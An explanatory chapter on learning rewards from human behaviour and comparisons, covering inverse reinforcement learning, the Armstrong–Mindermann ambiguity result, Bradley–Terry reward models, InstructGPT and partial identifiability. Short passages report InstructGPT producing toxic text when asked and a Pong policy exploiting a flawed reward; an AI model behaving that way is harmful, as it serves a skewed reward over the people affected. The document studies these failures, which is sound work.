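Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave it the start and destination of each of the other 7,403 trips. Its most likely route matched the driver's over 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The best rival method that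 also inferred a reward scored 77.7%, so most of the gain came from learning preferences rather than from the choice of method.

The rival method applied noisy rationality at each junction instead of to the whole route, which can distort the probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share the first turn. Choosing junction by junction gives those two a 25% chance each and the third route 50%, because the third branches off earlier. The formula above gives each route a one-in-three chance.

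Noisy rationality accounts well for occasional slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. If a driver takes a slow road every day because they have never heard of the shortcut, the model treats the choice as evidence that they like something about the slow road.

### The person who always turns left

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming how rational a person is. In their model, behaviour is the product of a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the resulting policy,

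π = p(R).

For any reward, there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour. The easiest one to construct ignores the reward and does what the person does. So if the planner can be anything, the observed behaviour can't rule out any reward.

A person who turns left at every junction is enough to show the problem:

| Explanation | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the person chooses | Best way to help |
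|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes left | 1 | 0 | Takes the better option | Turn left |
| Perfectly wrong-headed, likes right | 0 | 1 | Takes the worse option | Turn right |
| Turns left by habit, wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Turns left regardless | Either |

All three explanations predict a left turn at the next junction, so watching the person longer won't show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This makes it worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell faced. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that, for a standard model of noisy experts, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve Ng and Russell's ambiguity.

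It also limits what the taxi results can prove. Ziebart and colleagues measured how well their model predicted routes, and a model can predict routes perfectly while being wrong about what the driver wants.

The error could be serious for a machine that acts on the person's behalf. If the machine always turns left, it is always right under the first explanation but always wrong under the second. Choosing by coin toss loses half of the possible reward under either explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that a machine cannot guarantee much better. Regret is the reward a machine loses compared with the best policy, and whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

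### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The wrong-headed driver is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't lead to the right answer here. They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their argument starts from the fact that any explanation already contains the person's policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. A program for the true planner and reward therefore becomes a program for the policy with a small addition. Another small addition turns it into the "habit" explanation, which consists of the policy and a reward of zero. If c is the total length of these additions, then

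K(habit, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

So the habit explanation is at most slightly longer than the true one, however complicated the person is. The same is true of the explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what they do. This explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whichever action the person takes and 0 to every other action.

Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program, so the wrong-headed explanation is also close in length. For the left-turner, the reversal may add nothing, since "choose the smallest" is about as easy to write as "choose the largest", and "right is good" is as easy as "left is good".

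Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would count against it. They support this with psychological research on bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these people would have to specify how much of each price was bias in every situation, but the policy contains only the prices. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, which suggests that the policy doesn't settle the question.

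This part of the argument is plausible but less secure. If evolution built people with fairly separate mechanisms for wanting and planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain the true planner and reward. The true explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. Length would still not reliably distinguish it from them, because it could be shorter or longer by as little as c.

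### What counts as a reasonable language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could make the true explanation the simplest by inventing a language in which it is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long.

They exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the steps that turn any explanation into a degenerate one add at most c to its length, for some c that seems intuitively small. This definition assumes much of the conclusion, and they acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem. But the requirement is mild, because in most programming languages finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison.

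A language with short words for "want", "habit" and "mistake" might well favour sensible explanations of people's behaviour, but its designer would have to decide beforehand which behaviour counts as a mistake, and so would build the assumption about people into the vocabulary. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting the program's running time as well as its length still allows degenerate explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate explanations in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to allow mixtures of them.

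### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must supply "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about how things are implies how they ought to be. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish.

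Noisy rationality is an assumption of this kind. In the left-turner's case, it rules out a wrong-headed driver, who would have to choose the worse option more often than the better one. It also rules out a driver who turns left by habit and has no preference, since a noisily rational person with no preference would turn right half the time. But some people do act from habit, and the assumption cannot account for them.

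How an expert reaches a decision may also be evidence of their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand and calling his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confident play that his hand is even better. Her call fits both goals, although the two rewards are exact opposites. If an observer could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards, the first explanation would look right. The second would look right if she had judged them from Bob's manner and called because she expected to lose. The observer would still have to assume which parts of Alice's thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

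### Modelling people's mistakes

The no-go result applies to observers who assume almost nothing, so the practical question is how much they have to assume. One approach is to model particular biases. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. In hyperbolic discounting, a benefit loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that, which can make people change their minds as a temptation gets closer.

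In a hyperbolic model of discounting, the value of a benefit is its size divided by 1 plus the delay in hours. Suppose a pastry is worth 6 when eaten, and resisting it is worth 10 an hour later. Five hours ahead, the pastry is worth 6/6 = 1 and resisting is worth 10/7 ≈ 1.4, so the person plans a walk that avoids the bakery. At the counter, the pastry is worth 6 and resisting only 10/2 = 5, so they buy it. Under a model with fixed preferences and random slips, one of these choices has to be an error, and if the person passes the bakery often, the inferred preference will be for the pastry. The hyperbolic model explains both choices with the same two values. The data don't show whether impatience is a bias or part of what the person wants, so treating it as a bias is the modeller's decision.

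Listing biases one at a time could go on indefinitely, so Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. As Armstrong and Mindermann describe the method, a flexible model of the planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational. It can also learn from examples where the person's goal is known. If someone who wants to reach an exit quickly always turns left, the left turns are evidence of a bias, which the program can then allow for when the goal is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. It depends on somebody knowing the person's goal in some settings, and on the person having the same biases in the others.

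Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture fully how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, so it matters which errors in the assumed planner spoil the inference. A wrong guess about β is harmless in that it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order. If a person takes the stairs 88% of the time, noisy rationality implies a gap in reward of about 2 when β is 1 and about 1 when β is 2. Other errors reverse the order. A program that watches the person at the bakery counter and assumes that delays don't matter will infer that the pastry is worth more than resisting it, although the pastry's true value is 6 and that of resisting it is 10.

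### People who are still learning

Most methods also assume that the expert behaves the same way throughout the recordings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, a user of a film service tries various genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. The early choices are poor evidence of the user's tastes, because the user doesn't know them yet.

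How much the service can learn depends on how the user learns. If, first, the user is noisily rational about their current estimate of each genre, and that estimate approaches the truth, the service can infer the genres' relative rewards from how often the user picks each one. For example, if β is 1 and the user picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by log 2 ≈ 0.7, and the reward for comedies is higher than for documentaries by log 3 ≈ 1.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided the user learns quickly enough. They acknowledge that the model is demanding, since a person needs an accurate estimate of every option to make mistakes in exactly these proportions.

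The other model assumes only that the user's average loss, compared with always choosing the best genre, shrinks towards zero. The service can then identify the favourite by guessing that it is the user's latest choice, but it can't reliably learn anything else. A user who watches only thrillers from the start may dislike comedies or enjoy every genre equally, and no algorithm can tell which.

If a user always chooses thrillers, a film service that runs out of them has little evidence of what else to recommend. The better people get at choosing what they like most, the less often their choices show how they rank the other options. The service could find out by asking the user which of two other films they would rather see.

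## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Asking people to compare options can reveal preferences that their ordinary choices don't. A developer who learns a reward from comparisons still has to assume something about how people's choices reflect what they want. But picking the better of two short videos is much simpler than driving a taxi across Pittsburgh, so the developer has less to get wrong in that assumption.

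### Acting, comparing and fitting

Christiano and colleagues used two neural networks, a policy and a reward model that predicts which behaviour people will prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulator or video game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
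3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the raters' answers.

Early in training, a simulated robot mostly falls over, so the raters compare different ways of falling. Once it can stay up, the clips show it moving, and the raters begin to choose between fast and slow movement.

The rater judges a whole clip, but the reward model scores each step and adds these scores to get the clip's score. An Atari clip in these experiments had 25 steps. One answer doesn't show which steps made the clip better, but many answers together can. If raters watching a shooting game keep preferring clips that contain a hit, the reward model fits their answers best by giving a high reward to the steps where a shot lands. The policy then receives a reward at every step, including in the 99% of its play that nobody judges.

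To save the raters' time, Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models, usually three, to different random samples of the answers, then showed raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also asked questions less often as training continued. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from the untrained policy.

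### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one option depends on the difference between two hidden scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of two clips, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

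This is noisy rationality with only two options. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

The loss is the same log loss as in cloning, applied to the raters' answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

The sum runs over all the pairs. If the rater picks the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; if the second, the values are reversed. If the rater marks a tie, both are ½. The program discards any pair the rater marks "can't tell".

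Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total reward of 2 and the second a total of 1. The predicted chance that the rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the rater picks the first clip, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the rater picks the second, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training shifts the two totals closer together.

With the 10% allowance for random answers, the chance of preferring the first clip becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 ≈ 71%. That hardly matters for a close pair, but it matters a lot for an obvious one:

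| Clip totals | Allowance for random answers | Predicted preference for clip 1 | Loss if the rater picks clip 1 | Loss if the rater picks clip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | None | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 7 and 6 | None | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 and 1 | 10% | 71% | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 10 and 0 | None | Over 99.99% | Almost 0 | 10 |
| 10 and 0 | 10% | 95% | 0.05 | 3.0 |

Without the allowance for slips, one slip of the finger on an obvious pair adds 10 to the loss, more than seven wrong predictions on the close pair would add together. Training would then shrink large differences in reward to limit the effect of slips on the loss.

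The second row shows that adding 5 to both totals changes nothing. Comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues set its average to zero.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure the result. To hide it, they blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also kept runs going after a robot fell over, because an early ending would have revealed that falling is bad.

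For comparison, the researchers trained some policies on the true score and others on synthetic labels. A program produced these labels by always choosing the clip with the higher true score, so they contained no mistakes.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the method learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes a task easier to learn. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better.

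Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm. Early in training, a policy rarely overtakes anyone by chance, so it learns little from the true score, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In most of the other games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels.

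The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. With human labels, the policy never learned to beat the first level. With synthetic labels, it eventually performed close to a policy trained on the true score, so comparisons could in principle teach the game. The researchers think the short clips may have been confusing and hard to judge. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between human and synthetic labels may be due to chance.

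The method is meant to teach behaviour for which nobody has a score. The one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from another 800. A car in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300, although changes in the background confused it.

The backflip is impressive, but it is limited evidence that non-experts can teach such behavior, because the researchers made the comparisons themselves. Contractors made most of the comparisons for the standard tasks. The backflip also had no hidden score to check the result against, so people can judge it only by watching the videos.

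### A Pong player that wouldn't score

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, which worked badly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The labels in this test were synthetic, so rater mistakes can't explain this behavior. A more likely explanation is that early clips show a player who often misses the ball and rarely wins a point. A reward model fitted to those clips learns to penalize misses but learns little about scoring, so the policy gets very good at returning the ball but not at winning points.

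This resembles the problem DAgger solved for imitation. As a policy improves, it reaches situations its training data don't cover, so people have to keep judging its current behavior. More labels of the early clips would not have helped much, because the policy won so few points in them.

### Why not ask for scores?

A rater could instead give each clip a mark out of ten, but it is hard to keep marks consistent over thousands of clips. A robot that manages two steps might get an 8 on the first morning, when every other robot is falling over, and a 2 by the end of the week. A rater comparing two clips doesn't have to remember a standard. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

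The researchers also tested whether comparisons have an advantage when human inconsistency isn't a factor. They had a program supply either the exact true score of each clip or only the choice between two clips. On the robotics tasks, learning from the choices worked much better, even though they contain less information. The true scores varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. In the Atari games, where the researchers had in effect reduced each reward to its sign, neither format was consistently better. So the main reason to use comparisons is that people make them more consistently than they assign scores, though comparisons also make learning easier on some tasks.

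A comparison doesn't record how much better one clip was than the other. The Bradley–Terry formula infers the size of the difference from how often raters choose one kind of clip over another. If they prefer a smooth landing to a rough one 73% of the time, the formula implies a reward gap of 1. If they always prefer it, the data show only that the gap is large. Some developers also ask raters how strong their preference is. According to Lambert, Anthropic did this in early work with an eight-point scale, but reduced each answer to a simple choice before training the reward model.

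Clip length involved another trade-off. Longer clips were more useful for training the reward model per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time increased linearly with length.

### What the raters' instructions already specified

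The contractors judged the clips by instructions rather than by their own idea of what a good robot does. They received short task descriptions and a general rule to choose the clip "in which better things happen". The description for the one-legged robot was nearly a reward formula in words. The contractors were to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and, if both had moved about equally far, the one whose centre was higher.

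Some of the instructions were quite detailed. In one task, a robot arm had to reach for a red dot, and raters were told to prefer a clip where the arm stayed at a medium distance throughout to one where it was near the dot for part of the clip and far away for the rest. A penalty proportional to distance could score both clips equally, since distances of 5 and 5 add up to the same as 0 and 10. To match this preference, the penalty must grow faster than distance. Squaring the distance, for example, gives 50 for the first clip and 100 for the second.

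For Atari games, contractors first played the game for five minutes, then read a list of what was good and bad in it, such as shooting enemy ships ("good") and getting shot ("very bad"). Their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the player had got into its situation.

In the standard tasks, the raters were passing on a goal that the researchers had already put into words. Their comparisons linked those words to the sensor readings. "Standing upright" is easy to write in English, but a reward function has to express it in joint angles and positions. Ant's true reward already included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, and the raters' idea of upright turned out to be more useful than the bonus. The developer still has to write a specification, but can write it in ordinary language and have people interpret it. A mistake or omission in those instructions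 can still end up in the reward.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Good writing is at least as hard to define with a formula as a clean table is. Researchers had often scored summaries automatically with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a summary written by a person, so a good summary in different words gets a poor score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) replaced the formula with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

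The researchers used about 123,000 posts from Reddit, a discussion site, whose writers had included short summaries. They first fine-tuned language models to imitate these summaries. Raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. To build the reward model, the researchers took a fine-tuned language model and added a layer that outputs a single number. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss and used its score as the reward for the policy, with a penalty if the policy moved too far from the fine-tuned model.

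Unlike in the robot experiments, the reward model gave one score to the finished summary instead of adding up scores for each step. The researchers also collected labels in large batches and retrained between batches, instead of labeling and training at the same time. Later batches could still include summaries from the current policy, so the raters weren't limited to judging its early attempts.

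Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to copy human summaries. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. The largest improvement was in coverage, or how much of the post's important information a summary includes. In one post, a 20-year-old wrote about a date he had the next day. The copying model's summary said that he was going to the beach with a girl he had met recently and asked what to bring. The feedback-trained model's summary also mentioned that it was his first ever date, that they were cycling there, and that he was nervous and excited.

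Part of this gain came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length accounted for about a third of the difference between learning from feedback and copying. With length controlled for, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time. However, the reward model gave length too much weight. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

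The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although Stiennon and colleagues had trained them only on Reddit posts. The larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about summaries in general, not just the habits of Reddit users. ROUGE became less accurate as the summaries improved. It matched the raters' preferences about 57% of the time for pairs of summaries from the copying models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for pairs from the feedback-trained model. The learned reward models matched the raters' preferences on 62% of those harder pairs.

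It is less clear that comparing summaries is a better use of people's time than writing them. The comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers lacked the resources to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations to test against. The models trained by imitation learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The experiment shows that comparisons improved on imitating those summaries, but several thousand hours of careful writing might have improved on it too.

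### InstructGPT

OpenAI then applied the method to almost any request a user might make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of text, mostly from the internet. GPT-3 would often continue a request instead of carrying it out. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories.

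About 40 contractors provided the human data, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Training had three stages:

| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts | What the stage produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer to each prompt | About 13,000 | A policy that copies the writers |
| Reward model | A ranking of four to nine answers to each prompt | About 33,000 | A network that scores answers |
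| Reinforcement learning | Prompts only, with no labels | About 31,000 | The final policy, InstructGPT |

Rankings saved labour because a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. With one ranking per prompt, the 33,000 prompts would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

These pairs are not independent, though. If a rater puts answer A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing new. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely and got worse at predicting new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses. This also reduced computation, since the network processed each of nine answers once instead of going through 36 pairs.

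Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. In tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT models added information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

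The 85% rate at which labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's overstates what the human comparisons contributed. Giving GPT-3 a few well-chosen examples in its prompt lowered the rate to 71%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on written answers worked better than prompting it with examples, even without any comparisons, and training on comparisons then improved the model further.

Raters might favor a model trained by people like them, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT with a new group who had supplied no training data. These raters preferred it at about the same rate. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

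InstructGPT's mistakes show how much the instructions to raters and the choice of training prompts mattered. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict this and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told the raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. The raters did so, and the reward model learned to do the same. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, probably because few training prompts contained a false premise.

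The raters' instructions also changed between training and testing. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but in the final evaluation they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. It isn't surprising, then, that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When asked for biased or toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

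### Comparisons in recent models

Human comparisons still play a part in training language models, but a smaller and less direct one than in 2022. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using checkable rewards for one group of tasks and learned preferences for the rest. In Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage uses checkable rewards for tasks ranging from software engineering to office work.

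*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a model specialised in conversation that Nvidia trained mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data. For the Ultra model, Nvidia trained more than ten such specialists and then trained a single student model to match their word choices. Raters' preferences can therefore reach the model that people use indirectly, through a reward model and then a teacher.

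The reward model is now often a language model that reasons before it judges, rather than a network that outputs only a number. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge reads a conversation and two candidate answers, works through their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Human comparisons still help to train the judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains that Nvidia used reinforcement learning to bring the judge's scores and rankings closer to recorded ones, most of which came from two collections of human preferences. Step 3.5 Flash also has a reasoning judge, which estimates how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference answer. This judge is trained with a loss similar to the one in the 2017 experiments.

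These judges are also used for some of the work that human writers did for InstructGPT. To make example conversations for supervised fine-tuning, Nvidia had another developer's model, GLM-5, write several answers to each prompt and used its own judge to choose the best. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that relying on text from models makes the results drift towards a verbose, formulaic style. The model's developers brought back expert human answers as examples of style and quality.

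Collecting new preferences is expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract for preference data now costs roughly $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. He expects developers to throw away some of the early batches because of poor quality. Many teams therefore use existing human data or no human data at all. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from two published datasets. Nvidia generated other pairs by giving a strong model a slightly off-topic prompt, so that its answer was well written but bad, and pairing that answer with a good one from a weaker model.

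*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses a reward model that others had already trained. It takes its prompts from a well-known preference dataset but doesn't use the human choices in it. This makes the recipe cheap and easy to reproduce, but the reward model didn't suit every set of prompts. On one set, the reward rose slowly while the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

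DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has moved furthest from the 2022 procedure. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also judges answers against written rubrics, replacing a separate scoring network trained on large numbers of human labels. People supply only a small, varied set of annotations. DeepSeek reports that this method performs better, but a model that judges its own answers may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

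These reports come from developers who publish their models, and those developers may not be typical. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the training of their latest models between human and AI preferences. He also notes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how it collected them.

He thinks preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write differently and make different mistakes. Developers who reuse old comparisons lose some of this advantage, since a reward model fitted to another model's answers may contain little information about the new model's mistakes, much as the early Pong clips contained little about winning a point.

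## Checking what the data cannot settle

Newer comparisons can fill gaps that older ones left, but some gaps remain no matter how much data a developer collects, because several reward functions fit the data equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability. For instance, if someone always takes the stairs, their choices don't show how much they dislike the lift. That doesn't matter if a robot only has to choose between the two, but it does if the stairs are closed for an hour and the robot has to decide whether to wait.

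Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this observation into a general test. The developer first groups together all the rewards that would produce identical data, since a program that learns from the data could end up with any member of the group. The developer then asks whether the differences within a group matter for the intended use. Let f(R) be the data that people with reward R would produce in unlimited amounts, and g(R) the result the developer wants, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of rewards,

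f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The test assumes that the developer knows how people turn rewards into behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't establish.

### Changes that the data don't reveal

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. Skalse and colleagues describe several ways to change this reward without changing the data.

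Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation and rewards the system for moving to situations with a higher potential:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose rewards are discounted by a factor γ of 0.9 per step, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and the hall has a potential of 0. A robot in the hall gets an extra reward of 9 for entering the kitchen, −1 for each step it stays there and −10 for leaving. If it enters and leaves at once, the discounted extra rewards add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it stays forever, they add up to 9 − 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0. The total is the same for every run that starts in the hall, so shaping never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment.

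Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible results of an action but keeps the average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)],

where E is the average over the situations that the action can lead to. This is harmless only as long as those results stay equally likely.

Finally, the reward can take any value on transitions that the system never reaches, so R₂ has to equal R₁ only on the reachable ones. For example, data from a robot that has always worked indoors don't constrain its reward for driving through a puddle.

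| Data, in unlimited amounts | What they leave open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the situations the expert visits | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states, unreachable transitions | Yes |
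| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same potential for every starting situation, unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only transitions that can't happen | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some tasks everything except their order and which ones are zero | Not always |

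The assumption in the first row is that when several actions are equally good, the expert sometimes takes each of them. This rules out the all-zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell, because an expert with that reward would sometimes take every available action.

The fourth row assumes more favourable data than any real experiment provides, because its proof compares a single step with an empty clip, which nobody shows to raters. Nothing happens in an empty clip, so its total reward is 0. If raters prefer the step with probability P, its reward is log(P / (1 − P)) / β, where β again represents how reliably they choose. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the two clips in a pair were equally long, so the answers did not determine the zero point of the reward.

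In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain when adding a constant to the reward of every step matters. It is harmless if all runs have the same length, but it can change the best policy if they don't. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, which ends the run. If 2 is added to every step's reward, the robot gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to stay away from the goal. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish these two rewards. In grid worlds where runs could end early, they found that the usual method did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for this ambiguity.

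### Why a rater's mistakes can help

Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Knox and colleagues give the example of a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10, where refusing earns 0. The best policy takes the gamble if the win is 11, which makes it worth 0.5 on average, and refuses if the win is 9, which makes it worth −0.5. A rater who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing in both cases, so no number of these answers can show whether to gamble.

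However, how often a noisily rational rater makes mistakes shows the size of the difference in reward. If β is 0.1, this rater picks refusing over losing 73% of the time. They pick winning over refusing 75% of the time if the win is 11, but only 71% if it is 9. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the rater picks winning over refusing more often than they pick refusing over losing. But a developer would need roughly 4,000 answers to each question to tell 75% from 73% with reasonable confidence.

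Inferring the size of a preference from a rater's mistakes also depends on those mistakes following the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the rater answers at random 10% of the time, however different the clips are, and otherwise picks the better one. They would then make the better choice 95% of the time on both questions, and the developer would learn nothing about whether to gamble. Skalse and colleagues accept that many kinds of noise don't reveal the size of a difference. A more direct approach is to ask people whether they would take the gamble.

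### When the same action has different results

Redistribution over next states causes problems when a developer uses an inferred reward somewhere new. Suppose a robot can put a sponge away by throwing it at a bucket. In the training room, half of the throws land in the bucket and half on the floor. In the building where the robot will work, the bucket has a lid, so every throw lands on the floor.

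| | Sponge lands in bucket | Sponge lands on floor | Average in training | Average in the new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second reward | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If carrying the sponge to the bucket earns 0, an optimal expert in the training room throws it under either reward, so more demonstrations there can't show which reward is right. In the new building, a robot trained on the first reward keeps throwing the sponge, while one trained on the second carries it.

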